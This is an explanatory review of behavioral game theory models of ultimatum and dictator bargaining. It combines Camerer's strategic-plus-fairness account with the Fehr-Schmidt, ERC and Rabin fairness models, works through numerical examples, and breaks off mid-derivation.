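# Strategic incentives and inequity aversion combined in models of human bargaining

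## The ultimatum game and Camerer's two-motive explanation

Behavioral game theory is the part of economics that studies how people actually behave when each person's result depends on what the others do. Its standard bargaining experiment is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first ultimatum game experiment in 1982, and researchers have since run thousands more. People in these experiments offer more than players who cared only about their own earnings would, and they reject offers that such players would accept.

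The economist Colin Camerer, of the California Institute of Technology, explains this behaviour by two motives that act together. Bargainers have strategic incentives, which are reasons to act that come from how they expect the other player to respond. They also care about fairness, a concern that many later writers define more precisely as inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs whether one is behind or ahead. A hybrid model is one in which strategic incentives and inequity aversion jointly determine behaviour.

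### The two games and the self-interested prediction

Güth wanted the simplest possible strategic model of bargaining. In *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, Güth and Kocher (2013) recall that researchers usually ran earlier bargaining experiments face to face and let participants talk freely, so physical attraction or prior acquaintance could affect the result. A single take-it-or-leave-it offer between anonymous players removes most of these influences.

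In their notation the sum is p. The proposer keeps x and offers y, with x + y = p. The responder's answer δ equals 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, so the proposer earns δx and the responder earns δy. An accepted offer distributes the whole sum, so only a rejection wastes money. Some experimenters ask responders for a minimum acceptable offer, the smallest they would take, instead of showing them an offer.

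The dictator game drops the reply. One player divides the sum and the other has no say.

To predict the outcome of a game from such rules, game theorists need a solution concept, a method for deciding which outcomes to predict. The usual choice here is subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies in which every player makes the best choice at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. Game theorists find it by backward induction, solving the game from its last move to its first.

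Suppose a proposer can divide $10 in steps of 25 cents, and both players want only money for themselves and know this about each other. The responder accepts any positive offer, because rejecting it earns her nothing. The proposer anticipates this, so he offers 25 cents and keeps $9.75. An offer of zero leaves the responder indifferent between accepting and rejecting. If she would accept it, there is a second equilibrium in which he offers zero. In the dictator game the recipient cannot reject the division, so a self-interested dictator keeps the whole $10.

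Nash equilibrium, a weaker solution concept than subgame perfection, requires only that each player's strategy be the best one given the other's. Suppose the responder plans to refuse anything under $5 and the proposer offers exactly $5. Neither can gain by changing plans alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and the same reasoning works for every other division of the $10. Subgame perfection excludes this equilibrium because a self-interested responder who was actually offered $2 would accept, whatever she had planned. For this reason Güth and Kocher regard equal splits as a smaller problem for game theory than responders' actual rejections of low offers.

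### What people do

Camerer's *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory* (1997) summarized dozens of studies. Proposers typically offered 40 to 50 percent of the sum, and responders rejected offers below 20 percent about half the time, leaving the proposer with nothing. Dictators gave less, but still 20 to 30 percent on average. Small stakes do not explain the ultimatum results, since experimenters had replicated them in several countries with sums worth up to two months' wages.

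Later reviews agree with these figures, except on how often responders accept low offers. Güth and Kocher put average offers at 40 to 50 percent, with the equal split the most common offer. They report that acceptance rates approach zero "quite quickly" below 20 percent, whereas Camerer reports that about half of such offers are accepted. Grouping may explain part of the difference, since offers of 18 percent and 2 percent both count as below 20. Low offers are also rare, so estimates of how often responders reject them rest on few cases. Capraro, Polukarov and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperative Equilibrium beyond Social Dilemmas*, list as regularities that almost no proposer offers less than 20 percent or more than half, that the vast majority offer between 30 and 50 percent, and that responders reject offers below 25 percent with high probability.

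Meta-analyses, which pool results from many experiments, give similar averages. Cochard and Flage (2023), in *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, cite one in which ultimatum offers average 40 percent and responders reject 16 percent of them, and another in which dictators give 28.3 percent on average and 64 percent of dictators give something. The 16 percent covers all offers, most of which are close to half, so the rejection rate for low offers could be much higher.

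All these numbers come from an unusual setting, in which an experimenter hands money to people who did nothing to earn it. In the 1980s, Güth and Reinhard Tietz instead auctioned the two roles. Participants paid about twice as much to be proposer as to be responder, and hardly anyone then split the money equally. Responders got around a third, which matches the ratio of the prices. The rules of the game were the same, so a model that treats an equal split as fair in every setting will fail to predict such results.

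### Why one motive is not enough

A responder who is offered $2 out of $10 doesn't need to predict anyone's next move, because her answer ends the game. Experimenters normally pair anonymous strangers, so she has no reputation to protect either. If she rejects the offer, she gives up $2 to reduce the proposer's payoff from $8 to nothing. No strategic incentive explains that choice. A concern for efficiency might explain why people cooperate in other games, but it can't explain a rejection, which destroys the entire sum.

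Rejections might conceivably be mistakes. Camerer raises this possibility in connection with quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not always, and expect the same of others. Refusing a small offer costs the responder little, so this mistake should be fairly common, and proposers who know this will avoid very uneven offers. Güth and Kocher accept that this explanation correctly predicts more rejections at lower offers, but they deny that it can produce the very high rejection rates of offers that are unfair but still substantial. They seem right, at least if error is the only cause, because a responder who rejected $2 by mistake about half the time would be choosing no better than at random.

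Responders therefore want something besides money, so even a proposer who cares only about his own earnings may make a generous offer. Suppose that responders always accept $5 out of $10. Such a proposer should offer less only if the fraction of responders who would accept is at least $5 divided by the amount he would keep.

| Offer out of $10 | Proposer keeps, if the responder accepts | Acceptance rate that matches a sure $5 |
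|---|---|---|
| $1 | $9 | 56% |
| $2 | $8 | 63% |
| $3 | $7 | 71% |
| $4 | $6 | 83% |

If responders refuse half of all offers below $2, none of those offers earns the proposer more on average than an equal split. Güth and Kocher, citing Camerer's later book, report that proposers earn the most at observed rejection rates by offering either an equal split or about 40 percent. A purely selfish proposer who foresaw those rates would behave much as real proposers do. Ultimatum data alone would therefore be consistent with selfish proposers and inequity-averse responders.

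The dictator game, which removes the responder's veto, helps to separate the explanations. If proposers act from fairness alone, they should give the same amount in both games. Robert Forsythe, Joel Horowitz, N. E. Savin and Martin Sefton called this the fairness hypothesis and tested it in 1994. They found that ultimatum offers were significantly larger than dictator gifts. The meta-analysis *Social preferences across different populations* repeats the comparison with 96 observations of the ultimatum game and 144 of the dictator game, from about 30 countries each. It includes only games with real stakes of at least $4, anonymous players, at least eight possible offers, and no earlier game that could influence the choice. The comparison was less likely to reject the fairness hypothesis in less economically developed countries, so the gap between the two games is best established for richer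 countries, where most of the student subjects live.

That meta-analysis also contains an overly simple model of the strategic proposer, in which a risk-neutral proposer correctly guesses responders' minimum acceptable offers and offers their average. Suppose that, in a $10 game, half of all responders would accept anything and the other half insist on $4, so the average is $2. Only the undemanding half would accept $2, so offering it earns the proposer $4 on average, which is less than the $5 from offering nothing or the $6 from offering $4. The best offer depends on how many more responders each extra dollar wins over. This does not affect the comparison between the two games, but it makes the average ultimatum offer a poor measure of what responders consider tolerable.

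The distribution of offers is more informative than the averages. About 36 percent of dictators give nothing, yet almost no one offers less than 20 percent in an ultimatum game. If the people in the two kinds of experiment are broadly alike, around a third of them would give nothing freely but offer a sizeable share when the other player can reject it. Self-interest and foresight describe these people well, but not the 64 percent of dictators who give something without any threat of rejection.

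Proposers differ in how much they raise their offers when the responder can reject them. A person who gives half in both games adds nothing, while a person who gives nothing as a dictator may add $4 or $5. The 12-point gap between the average dictator gift of 28 percent and the average ultimatum offer of 40 percent can therefore come from many people who adjust a little or from a minority who adjust a lot. This makes it unsafe to attribute 28 points of a 40 percent offer to fairness and the other 12 to fear of rejection. A hybrid model has to reproduce the distribution of these adjustments as well as the mean.

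### What Camerer proposed

Both halves of the explanation stand next to each other in Camerer's 1997 article. People dislike unfair treatment and reject low offers even though they end up with nothing. Proposers seem to anticipate this, and they offer 40 to 50 percent to reduce the risk. Further on he counts ultimatum offers as evidence of strategic sophistication, because they "accurately forecast what others will reject". He uses the dictator game to measure how much proposers would give without that risk. (Camerer and the economist Richard Thaler had already introduced readers of the same journal to both games in 1995, in a column with the title "Ultimatums, Dictators and Manners".)

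On the fairness side he did not settle on inequity aversion. He began from an older idea, a utility function in which player 1 puts some weight a on the other player's payoff:

u₁(x₁, x₂) = v(x₁) + a·v(x₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two payoffs and v is the value of money to whoever receives it. A positive a is sympathy and a negative a is envy. If v(x) = x, a responder who accepts $2 out of $10 has a utility of 2 + 8a, and one who rejects has a utility of 0, so she rejects when a is below −0.25. Accepting $4 gives her 4 + 6a, so she rejects that offer only when a is below about −0.67. It therefore takes stronger envy to reject the larger offer.

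A dictator's gift requires a positive weight and a rejection requires a negative one, so anyone who would do both needs a weight that changes with the circumstances. It might depend on who is ahead, as in the model Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed two years later with their envy and guilt parameters, or on how the other player has behaved. Camerer favoured the second approach. He endorsed a model by the economist Matthew Rabin in which a turns positive towards a player who has been kind and negative towards one who has been mean, and in which these feelings count for relatively less as the sums of money grow. Camerer's main reason was that people accept an uneven split more readily when a chance device produces it than when it comes from a proposer who profits by it. A model based only on final payoffs cannot explain that difference.

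Camerer's textbook *Behavioral Game Theory* (2003) divides the subject between two chapters. Chapter 2 covers ultimatum, dictator and trust experiments and compares several theories of them, including inequity aversion, altruism and Rabin's fairness equilibrium. Chapter 4 covers bargaining with alternating offers and includes a section on limited computation. Camerer concludes that players in the ultimatum game are far from the equilibrium that self-interest implies, but roughly in equilibrium once the theory allows for responders' wish to be treated fairly, because proposers' offers come close to maximizing expected profit at the rejection rates they face. His explanation therefore combines two motives, with responders caring about fairness and proposers choosing their offers strategically in response.

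Capraro and colleagues credit Camerer's book with the suggestion that ultimatum players are most likely moved by, in Capraro and colleagues' wording, "a combination of strategic incentives and inequity aversion". The phrase is reasonable shorthand, but it specifies inequity aversion, whereas Camerer also treated reciprocity as a possible motive, and it does not separate the proposer's motives from the responder's. Evidence that intentions matter would count against this short version but leave much of what Camerer wrote in 1997 intact.

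### Three meanings of "strategic"

Writers on hybrid models also use "strategic" to mean quite different things, so a result that supports one of them may be irrelevant to the others.

In Camerer's account of the ultimatum game, a strategic proposer anticipates rejection. He forms a belief about which offers the responder would refuse and chooses his offer accordingly. This takes only one step of reasoning. He needs to believe that some offers are riskier than others, but not that the responder is selfish or even rational. If he also adds a safety margin out of caution, a high offer reflects his dislike of risk as much as his skill at prediction.

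Working back through several rounds is more demanding. Suppose that a responder who rejects the first division of $10 can then propose a division of $4, after which the game ends. If both players are self-interested, she could keep nearly all of the $4, so the first proposer must offer her about $4 at the start. To work this out, he has to begin from a round that may never take place. An offer of $4 in this game can come from calculation alone, although it looks just like a fair-minded offer in the one-round game. Camerer doubted that people reason this way without training. Studies of how people learn chess and computer programming suggest that backward reasoning is unnatural and difficult, and he described bargainers as using limited lookahead, which means examining only the first round or two. He credited proposers with foresight about rejection but doubted that they carry out full backward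 induction. A hybrid model that solves a long game by subgame perfection assumes more about its players than he did.

Capraro and colleagues use "strategic" in a different sense, **pursuing joint gain**. The strategic component of their model is a tendency to maximize a utility that depends on social welfare, the sum of the players' payoffs. It is part of their own solution concept, cooperative equilibrium, in which players first consider acting as a fair coalition and then play a restricted version of the game. In a one-round ultimatum game, the joint payoff is $10 after any acceptance and zero after a rejection. Joint gain therefore gives both players a reason to agree but no reason to prefer one division to another, and on its own it would lead responders to accept every offer. A proposer who fears rejection, by contrast, may care only about his own earnings. Forsythe and his co-authors'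 finding that offers fall when responders lose the veto is evidence that proposers fear rejection, but not that they try to maximize the total, because the total in the dictator game is the same whatever the dictator gives.

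## Fairness in the utility function, strategy in the equilibrium

Economists usually combine the two motives by adding inequity aversion to the utility function, so that each player cares about the other's payoff as well as his own. They then look for the subgame perfect equilibrium, as they would with selfish players. The equilibrium accounts for strategic incentives because each player's best choice depends on how the other will respond. In a one-round ultimatum game, this method requires little more of the proposer than Camerer did, except that he must know how common each kind of responder is.

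### The Fehr-Schmidt function

Much of the later work starts from a function that Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, published in 1999. For two players i and j with money payoffs xᵢ and xⱼ, player i's utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ · max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ · max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

A player who is behind loses α units of utility (the envy parameter) for every dollar of the gap, and a player who is ahead loses β (the guilt parameter). With more than two players, each player's loss is the average across his comparisons with every other player.

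Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1, and no larger than α, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. They believe some people enjoy being ahead, but leave them out because including them would hardly change the outcome of the games in question. At β = 0.5, a player who is ahead doesn't care whether he keeps a dollar or gives it to the other player, since the transfer costs him $1 and closes the gap by $2. At β = 1, he would throw away a dollar to shrink his lead, which they find implausible. They put no upper limit on α. Someone with α = 4 would pay $1 to take $1.25 away from a person who is ahead of him.

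Collecting terms gives a utility of (1 + α)xᵢ − αxⱼ for a player who is behind and (1 − β)xᵢ + βxⱼ for one who is ahead. A player therefore puts negative weight on the other's money when behind and positive weight on it when ahead. Both signs are necessary for the same person to refuse low offers and also give money away as a dictator.

The utility function also needs a standard of fairness. Fehr and Schmidt use equal payoffs, on the grounds that participants enter the laboratory as equals and get their roles by chance. That argument does not cover Güth and Tietz's experiments, in which participants bid for their roles at auction.

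### The responder's threshold and the proposer's offer

Let the sum be 1 and the offer s. A responder who accepts less than half receives s and ends up behind by 1 − 2s, so her utility is s − α(1 − 2s). If she rejects, both players get nothing and her utility is 0. She therefore accepts when

s ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

Even a modestly envious responder rejects substantial offers. With α = 1/3 she rejects anything below 20 percent of the sum, and with α = 0.75 anything below 30 percent. The threshold approaches one half as α grows but never reaches it, so she always accepts an equal split. She also accepts anything above half, because with β below 1 her guilt never outweighs the money.

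The proposer is never behind if he offers half or less, so only his guilt parameter matters for his own sense of fairness. If the responder accepts, his utility is

(1 − s) − β(1 − 2s) = (1 − β) − (1 − 2β)s

When β is above 0.5, the proposer's utility rises with s until the split is equal, so he offers half even if he has no fear of rejection. When β is below 0.5, his utility falls as s rises, so he wants to offer as little as the responder will accept.

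If the proposer knows the responder's α, he offers exactly her threshold and she accepts. Rejections therefore occur in the model only when he doesn't know her α. In that case he knows how α is distributed among responders, so he expects an offer s below one half to be accepted with probability equal to the fraction of responders whose α is at most s / (1 − 2s). Raising the offer makes acceptance more likely but leaves him a smaller share if she accepts.

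### A worked example

Fehr and Schmidt chose a simple distribution of the two parameters to match ultimatum data, which other economists later disputed. They list the values of α and β separately, and pairing them from lowest to highest gives four types of player. Thirty percent have α = 0 and β = 0 and accept any positive offer. Another 30 percent have α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 and reject offers below a quarter of the sum. Another 30 percent have α = 1 and β = 0.6 and reject offers below a third. The remaining 10 percent have α = 4 and β = 0.6 and reject offers below four ninths.

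A risk-neutral proposer divides $10 with a responder drawn at random from this population. His expected utility is the probability of acceptance times his utility from an accepted offer, since a rejection gives him 0.

| Offer | Responders who accept | Expected utility, β = 0 | Expected utility, β = 0.25 | Expected utility, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 30% | 3.00 | 2.25 | 1.20 |
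| $2.50 | 60% | 4.50 | 3.75 | 2.70 |
| $3.33 | 90% | **6.00** | 5.25 | 4.20 |
| $4.44 | 100% | 5.56 | **5.28** | 4.89 |
| $5.00 | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 | **5.00** |

Offers between these amounts are never better, because a proposer with little guilt would pay more without getting any more responders to accept, and a proposer with β = 0.6 would rather offer the full $5.

A completely selfish proposer offers a third of the sum, $3.33. Raising the offer to $4.44 would persuade the remaining 10 percent of responders to accept, but it would cost him $1.11 every time one of the other 90 percent accepted. The proposer with β = 0.25 raises his offer because guilt makes the money he gives up worth less to him. His expected utility is only slightly higher with the larger offer, 5.28 against 5.25, and he would prefer the smaller one if β were below about 0.235. If β were 0.2, he would offer $3.33 like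 the selfish proposer, and the average offer in the population would fall from $4.33 to $4.00.

The average offer of $4.33, or 43 percent, agrees well with experiments, but this is weak evidence for the model because Fehr and Schmidt picked the guilt parameters to reproduce the observed offers. Rejections fit less well. In the model, only selfish proposers make an offer that anyone refuses, and only a tenth of responders refuse it, so 3 percent of all offers are rejected. The rate is 16 percent in the meta-analysis that Cochard and Flage cite. Real proposers seem to know less about responders than the model's proposers do, or real responders make choices that their α does not explain.

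### How much of the offer is strategic

As dictators, the same people face no veto. Those with β below 0.5 keep everything and those with β = 0.6 give half.

| Guilt parameter | Share of people | Gift as dictator | Offer as proposer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | $0 | $3.33 | $3.33 |
| 0.25 | 30% | $0 | $4.44 | $4.44 |
| 0.6 | 40% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| Average | | $2.00 | $4.33 | $2.33 |

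By this measure the threat of rejection accounts for $2.33 of the average offer, a little over half. All of it comes from the 60 percent of people who would otherwise give nothing.

The split changes if we instead set every proposer's guilt to zero and leave the responders unchanged. Everyone then offers $3.33 for strategic reasons alone, so the proposers' own fairness adds only $1.00 to the average offer. Guilt alone would produce an average of $2.00 and strategy alone $3.33, which add up to more than the actual average. The motives overlap for the 40 percent with strong guilt, who would offer $3.33 strategically if they did not already want to offer $5. They reinforce each other for people with β = 0.25, who would offer nothing from guilt alone and $3.33 from strategy alone but offer $4.44 with both. The strategic share of an offer therefore depends on which motive we remove, even when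 every parameter is known.

The dictator results provide a better test than the offers, because Fehr and Schmidt did not use them to choose the parameters. The model predicts an average gift of 20 percent, which is typical according to Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, though somewhat less than the 28 percent in the larger meta-analysis. But the model gets the distribution wrong, because it predicts that 60 percent of dictators give nothing, 40 percent give half, and nobody gives an amount in between. Fehr and Schmidt report that in the 1994 experiment by Forsythe and his co-authors, about 20 percent gave nothing, 20 percent gave half, and 60 percent gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt attribute this error to the utility function being linear, and propose one in which each further dollar of advantage causes more guilt than the last.

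That change would make intermediate gifts possible. It would also alter the table above, since a dictator who gives $2 and offers $4.50 adjusts by $2.50, which is impossible in the linear model.

### Comparing oneself with the average

Bolton and Ockenfels (2000) offered a rival model a year later in *ERC*, which stands for equity, reciprocity and competition. They too assume that people care about their own money and their relative standing, but they define standing as a player's share of the total payoff, σᵢ. Player i's utility depends on this share and on his own payoff, xᵢ. For a given xᵢ, his utility is highest when σᵢ equals 1/n, where n is the number of players, so that he receives exactly the average payoff.

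With two players this leads to much the same behaviour as the Fehr-Schmidt function, except near an equal split, where a very small departure from equality causes almost no discomfort in ERC. Take a dictator whose utility is (1 − s) − b(1 − 2s)², a simple function with this property. For b above 1/4 he does best by giving s = 1/2 − 1/(8b). With b = 0.5 he gives a quarter, a kind of gift that the linear model rules out. But no finite b makes him give exactly half, because keeping slightly more than half adds more to his utility than the resulting inequality takes away. Fehr and Schmidt raise this as an objection to ERC, since equal splits are common in both games.

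Their own explanation of equal splits also has a weakness. It needs β above 0.5, so a large part of the population must prefer giving a dollar to a poorer person over keeping it. The economist Julio Rotemberg finds that much altruism implausible, according to Cooper and Kagel's *Other-Regarding Preferences* (2013). Cooper and Kagel think it more likely that people who split equally are following a social norm and want to look fair. If they are right, the β of 0.6 in the worked example fits the behaviour of 40 percent of people but misdescribes their motive.

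With three players, the two models differ. Suppose you always receive $5, and the other two receive either $5 each or $9 and $1. You have a third of the total in both cases, so in ERC you are equally content. In the Fehr-Schmidt function, the unequal division puts you $4 behind one person and $4 ahead of the other. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, your utility drops from 5 to 1.8.

Early three-person experiments favoured Ockenfels and Bolton's model, ERC. Werner Güth and Eric van Damme let a proposer divide money among himself, a responder and a bystander with no say. Proposers gave the bystander very little, and no responder appeared to reject an offer for the bystander's sake. This result fits ERC, in which the responder cares only about her own share.

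John Kagel and Katherine Wolfe then designed a harder test, which Cooper and Kagel describe. A proposer divided $15 among three people, and one of the other two, chosen at random, could then veto the division. If this responder vetoed it, she and the proposer got nothing, but the third player received a consolation prize of $0, $1, $3 or $12, depending on the treatment. In ERC any positive prize should stop rejections, because a responder who rejects gets no money and a zero share of a positive total. The Fehr-Schmidt function allows some rejections when the prize is small, but a $12 prize should eliminate nearly all of them, since rejecting puts the responder $12 behind the third player. Responders appeared to ignore the third player's payoff, rejecting 21 percent of offers when the prize was $0 and 20 percent when it was $12.

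This result is less of a problem for inequity aversion in the two-person ultimatum game, where responders can compare themselves only with the proposer. But it makes it doubtful that a general dislike of inequality explains rejections, because many responders tolerated a larger gap with one person in order to punish another.

### Bargaining without a fixed end

The standard method also applies to bargaining that can go on indefinitely. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum until one of them accepts. Each round of delay multiplies their utility by a factor δ between 0 and 1. Two selfish players with the same δ agree at once, and the first proposer keeps 1/(1 + δ) of the sum, which is two thirds when δ = 0.5.

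Kohler and Schlag (2019), in *Inequality Aversion Causes Equal or Unequal Division in Alternating-Offer Bargaining*, solved this game for two players who have the same α, β and δ and know it. If β is above 0.5, they split the sum equally at once. If β is below 0.5, they also agree at once, and the first proposer keeps

x = (1 + α − βδ) / (1 + 2α + δ(1 − 2β))

He finds this share by making the responder indifferent between accepting now and waiting one round to become the proposer herself.

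Envy and guilt have opposite effects on the first proposer's share. When δ is 0.5 and neither is present, he takes 67 percent. With α = 0.5 and no guilt, his share falls to 60 percent, because an envious responder gets less out of accepting a small share and he has to offer her more. With β = 0.25 and no envy, his share rises to 70 percent. Guilt makes the division less equal because it weakens the responder's bargaining position. If she waits, she will be the one who takes 70 percent, but her guilt will reduce the value of that outcome from 0.70 to 0.60. Discounted by half, it is worth 0.30 to her today, so she accepts 30 percent.

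When α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the first proposer keeps 61 percent. Kohler and Schlag show that the division is more equal than Rubinstein's whenever α exceeds δβ. Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that α is at least as large as β guarantees this for people with any inequity aversion and any impatience. Inequity-averse people can reach a more unequal division than Rubinstein's only if they mind being ahead more than being behind.

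These results are hard to test against actual bargains. Players who know each other's preferences never reject an offer, so the model cannot explain breakdown or delay. Patience alone can produce an almost equal division, so such a division is not evidence of fairness. With δ = 0.95, for example, two selfish players divide the sum 51 to 49.

### Adding a moral question

The Fehr-Schmidt function allows people to have double standards. Someone with α = 4 and β = 0, facing the population in the worked example, would offer a third of the sum as a proposer and refuse a third as a responder. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, add a motive that works against this. People in their model also ask what they would earn if the other person acted as they do. The utility function becomes

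uᵢ = (1 − κ)·π(xᵢ, xⱼ) − α·max(πⱼ − πᵢ, 0) − β·max(πᵢ − πⱼ, 0) + κ·π(xᵢ, xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a player's complete strategy, an offer and a minimum acceptable offer, which he chooses before he knows his role. The function π gives the value of the money he receives, and πᵢ and πⱼ are the two players' actual payoffs. The degree of morality, κ, lies between 0 and 1, and the last term is his payoff in an imaginary game against a copy of himself. If he offers less than he would accept, the copy refuses and the term is zero. Otherwise it is largest at an equal split, because each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. A higher κ therefore pushes offers towards half and discourages people from demanding more than they would give.

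Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe keep the new utility function, but in their main analysis they replace ordinary equilibrium with players who choose the best strategy given their own, possibly mistaken, beliefs about others. The equilibrium version has many solutions and never produces a rejection. For simplicity, they set β to zero in the theoretical part.

How morality affects rejections is easiest to see if money has the same value at every level. As long as a person offers at least as much as she demands, her minimum acceptable share is then

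α / (1 − κ + 2α)

With κ = 0, this is the Fehr-Schmidt threshold. With α = 0.5, it rises from 25 percent at κ = 0 to 29 percent at κ = 0.25. With α = 0, it is zero for any κ below 1, so a moral person without envy accepts every offer. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe conclude that spite, their term for a positive α, drives rejections and that morality amplifies its effect. In the formula, morality reduces the weight on the money a responder receives but leaves her envy at full strength. She rejects more offers because money matters less to her, and the formula includes no judgement that the proposer did wrong.

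They list four experimental findings that the model explains together:

- High minimum acceptable offers occur both among dictators who give nothing and among those who give a lot.
- People who score higher on measures of morality or norm-following demand more as responders.
- Responders are more likely to refuse an offer that is lower than the one they would have made.
- People who offer more also say they would demand more.

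Inequity aversion can accommodate some of this on its own. The Fehr-Schmidt function allows a person to have a high α and a β of zero, and such a person would keep everything as a dictator and refuse many offers as a responder. The worked example has no such people only because of how it pairs α with β. If the two rise together, as they do there, generous proposers are also demanding responders, which is the fourth finding. The moral model has an advantage here because it derives the link between offers and demands, while inequity aversion has to assume that α and β are correlated. Only the moral model has a parameter that a questionnaire about morality might plausibly measure.

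Its quantitative predictions have been poor so far. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe estimated the parameters from 96 participants in an experiment that Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger ran in Tilburg, and predicted how these people would play ultimatum and dictator games. Their preferred version has three groups. The first, 29 percent of people, would give about 38 percent of the sum as dictators and refuse ultimatum offers below about 1.4 percent. The second, 38 percent of people, would give nothing and refuse offers below about 3 percent. The remaining third would give about 10 percent and accept any offer. So two kinds of people reject offers, as in the first finding, but they reject only tiny ones. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe compare these predictions with an experiment by Pablo Brañas-Garza and colleagues, in which the average minimum acceptable offer was about a third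 of the sum.

They treat the exercise as qualitative and give several reasons for the gap. One is that the Tilburg participants were unusually tolerant, since 81 percent accepted a split of 85 to 15. The assumed value of money probably matters too. They use a logarithmic curve, which makes the first few euros so valuable that hardly anyone would refuse them. In the linear formula above, the parameters of the group that gives nothing (α = 0.28 and κ = 0.19) would imply a minimum acceptable offer of 20 percent. Estimates from one curve do not carry over to another, but the difference suggests that predicted thresholds depend heavily on the choice of curve, which has little to do with fairness or morality.

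### Arguments for and against

The main argument for putting fairness into the utility function is that this approach needs few parameters and applies to any game with money payoffs. Once a researcher fixes the distribution of α and β, they can use standard game theory to predict behavior in a game that nobody has played yet.

The best illustration is a game in which Alvin Roth and colleagues had nine proposers make simultaneous offers to one responder, who could accept or reject the highest. In all four countries where they ran it, the responder soon received almost everything. Fehr and Schmidt prove that inequity-averse players will behave like selfish ones in this game. Suppose there are two proposers, and one has offered $8 out of $10. If the other loses, he earns nothing and is $8 behind the responder and $2 behind his rival. If he wins by offering a cent more, he earns about $2, is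 only about $6 behind the responder, and is ahead of his rival. Outbidding is better for any α and any β below 1. No single proposer can bring about an equal outcome, so a concern for equality gives him no reason to offer less.

With one proposer and several competing responders, a single responder with α = 0 makes refusal pointless for the others. In the worked example's population, 83 percent of groups of five include at least one such person. Güth and two co-authors ran this game with five responders, and by the fifth round 71 percent of responders would accept an offer of zero. These results matter for hybrid models because the same preferences lead to equal splits in one game and extreme inequality in another when only the strategic situation changes. Avner Shaked objects that a theory can fit almost any outcome if modelers can freely choose the distribution of preferences. His objection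 has less force when proposers compete, because the prediction is then the same for every distribution.

The main argument against this approach is that a function of final payoffs ignores intentions. Fehr and Schmidt knew this and accepted it to keep their model solvable. Rabin's fairness equilibrium does include intentions, but it covers only two players who choose simultaneously, so it could not handle the market games. As a partial defence, Fehr and Schmidt suggested that people infer bad intentions from unequal offers, so α may already include the wish to punish a proposer who chose to be greedy. In that case, α would be lower when a chance device makes the offer, as experiments by Sally Blount indicate, but it should stay the same across all games in which a person makes the offer deliberately.

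Armin Falk, Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested responders in such games, and Cooper and Kagel report the results. In each of four games, the proposer could offer to keep 8 and give the responder 2. The games differed only in his alternative, which was 5 and 5, 2 and 8, 10 and 0, or no alternative. A responder with Fehr-Schmidt preferences should treat the offer of 2 the same way in all four games, rejecting it if her α is above 1/3. Responders instead rejected it significantly more often when the proposer could have chosen 5 and 5 than in any other game. Proposers seem to have expected this, since 31 percent of them chose the 8 and 2 division in that game, against 73 percent when the alternative was 2 and 8 and all of them when it was 10 and 0. A fixed α cannot explain this pattern even if it includes a reaction to intentions, because the proposer made a deliberate choice in three of the four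 games.

Eighteen percent of responders refused the offer of 2 even when the proposer had no choice, and Falk and his co-authors regard these refusals as evidence of pure inequity aversion. In Fehr and Schmidt's published distribution, 70 percent of responders have an α high enough to refuse that offer.

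## Both motives inside the solution concept

Responders in Falk and colleagues' games reacted to offers the proposer could have made but didn't. A function of final payoffs leaves those offers out. Theorists can instead change the solution concept so that fairness helps determine which outcomes count as equilibria. Rabin's fairness equilibrium lets people respond to each other's intentions. Cooperative equilibrium limits the game to outcomes that a fair coalition might accept, and Capraro and colleagues present it as a way to combine Camerer's two motives.

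### Fairness equilibrium

In *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, Rabin (1993) presents the model that Camerer later endorsed, in which people repay kindness and punish meanness. He uses a coordination game to show why ordinary payoffs cannot represent this behavior. Two players each choose between an opera and a boxing match, and they get nothing unless they choose the same event. Player 1 would rather meet at the opera, and player 2 at the boxing match.

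Suppose player 2 chooses boxing. If player 1 believes she expects him there, he sees nothing mean in her choice and joins her. If he believes she expects him at the opera, he concludes she is giving up her own evening to spoil his, and when the stakes are small, he prefers to go to the opera and spoil hers. Player 2's action is the same in both cases, so payoffs that depend only on actions cannot make player 1 strictly prefer boxing in one and opera in the other. His utility has to depend on what he thinks she believes.

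Rabin measures player 1's kindness to player 2 as

f₁ = (π₂ − π₂ᵉ) / (π₂ʰ − π₂ᵐⁱⁿ)

Here π₂ is the money that player 1's choice gives her, and π₂ʰ and π₂ᵐⁱⁿ are the most and the least he could have given her, taking her strategy as fixed. The equitable payoff, π₂ᵉ, is midway between π₂ʰ and the least he could have given her without wasting money. If he has no influence over her payoff, his kindness is zero. His utility is

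U₁ = π₁ + f₂ · (1 + f₁)

where f₂ is how kind he believes she is being to him. If he thinks she is mean, f₂ is negative and he gains by being mean in return. In a fairness equilibrium both players maximize this utility and all their beliefs are correct.

Rabin cites the ultimatum game as evidence for his assumptions. He notes in a footnote that proposers may make fair offers both because they know responders may reject unfair ones and because they prefer to be fair. Camerer named the same two motives in his article four years later. Rabin's formal example is a monopolist who sets a price while a customer decides the most she will pay. This is an ultimatum game in which the customer, as the responder, names her minimum acceptable offer in advance.

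Let the sum be S, and suppose the proposer keeps m and offers exactly her minimum, S − m. He could have offered her all of S, and he could not have offered less than S − m without a rejection. The equitable payoff is midway between these amounts, so his kindness is −m/(2S). If she accepts, she is neither kind nor mean, because acceptance serves her own interest too, and her utility is S − m − m/(2S). If she rejects, her own kindness is −1, which cancels the second term of the utility function and leaves her with 0. She therefore accepts only if her share of the sum is at least

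1 / (1 + 2S)

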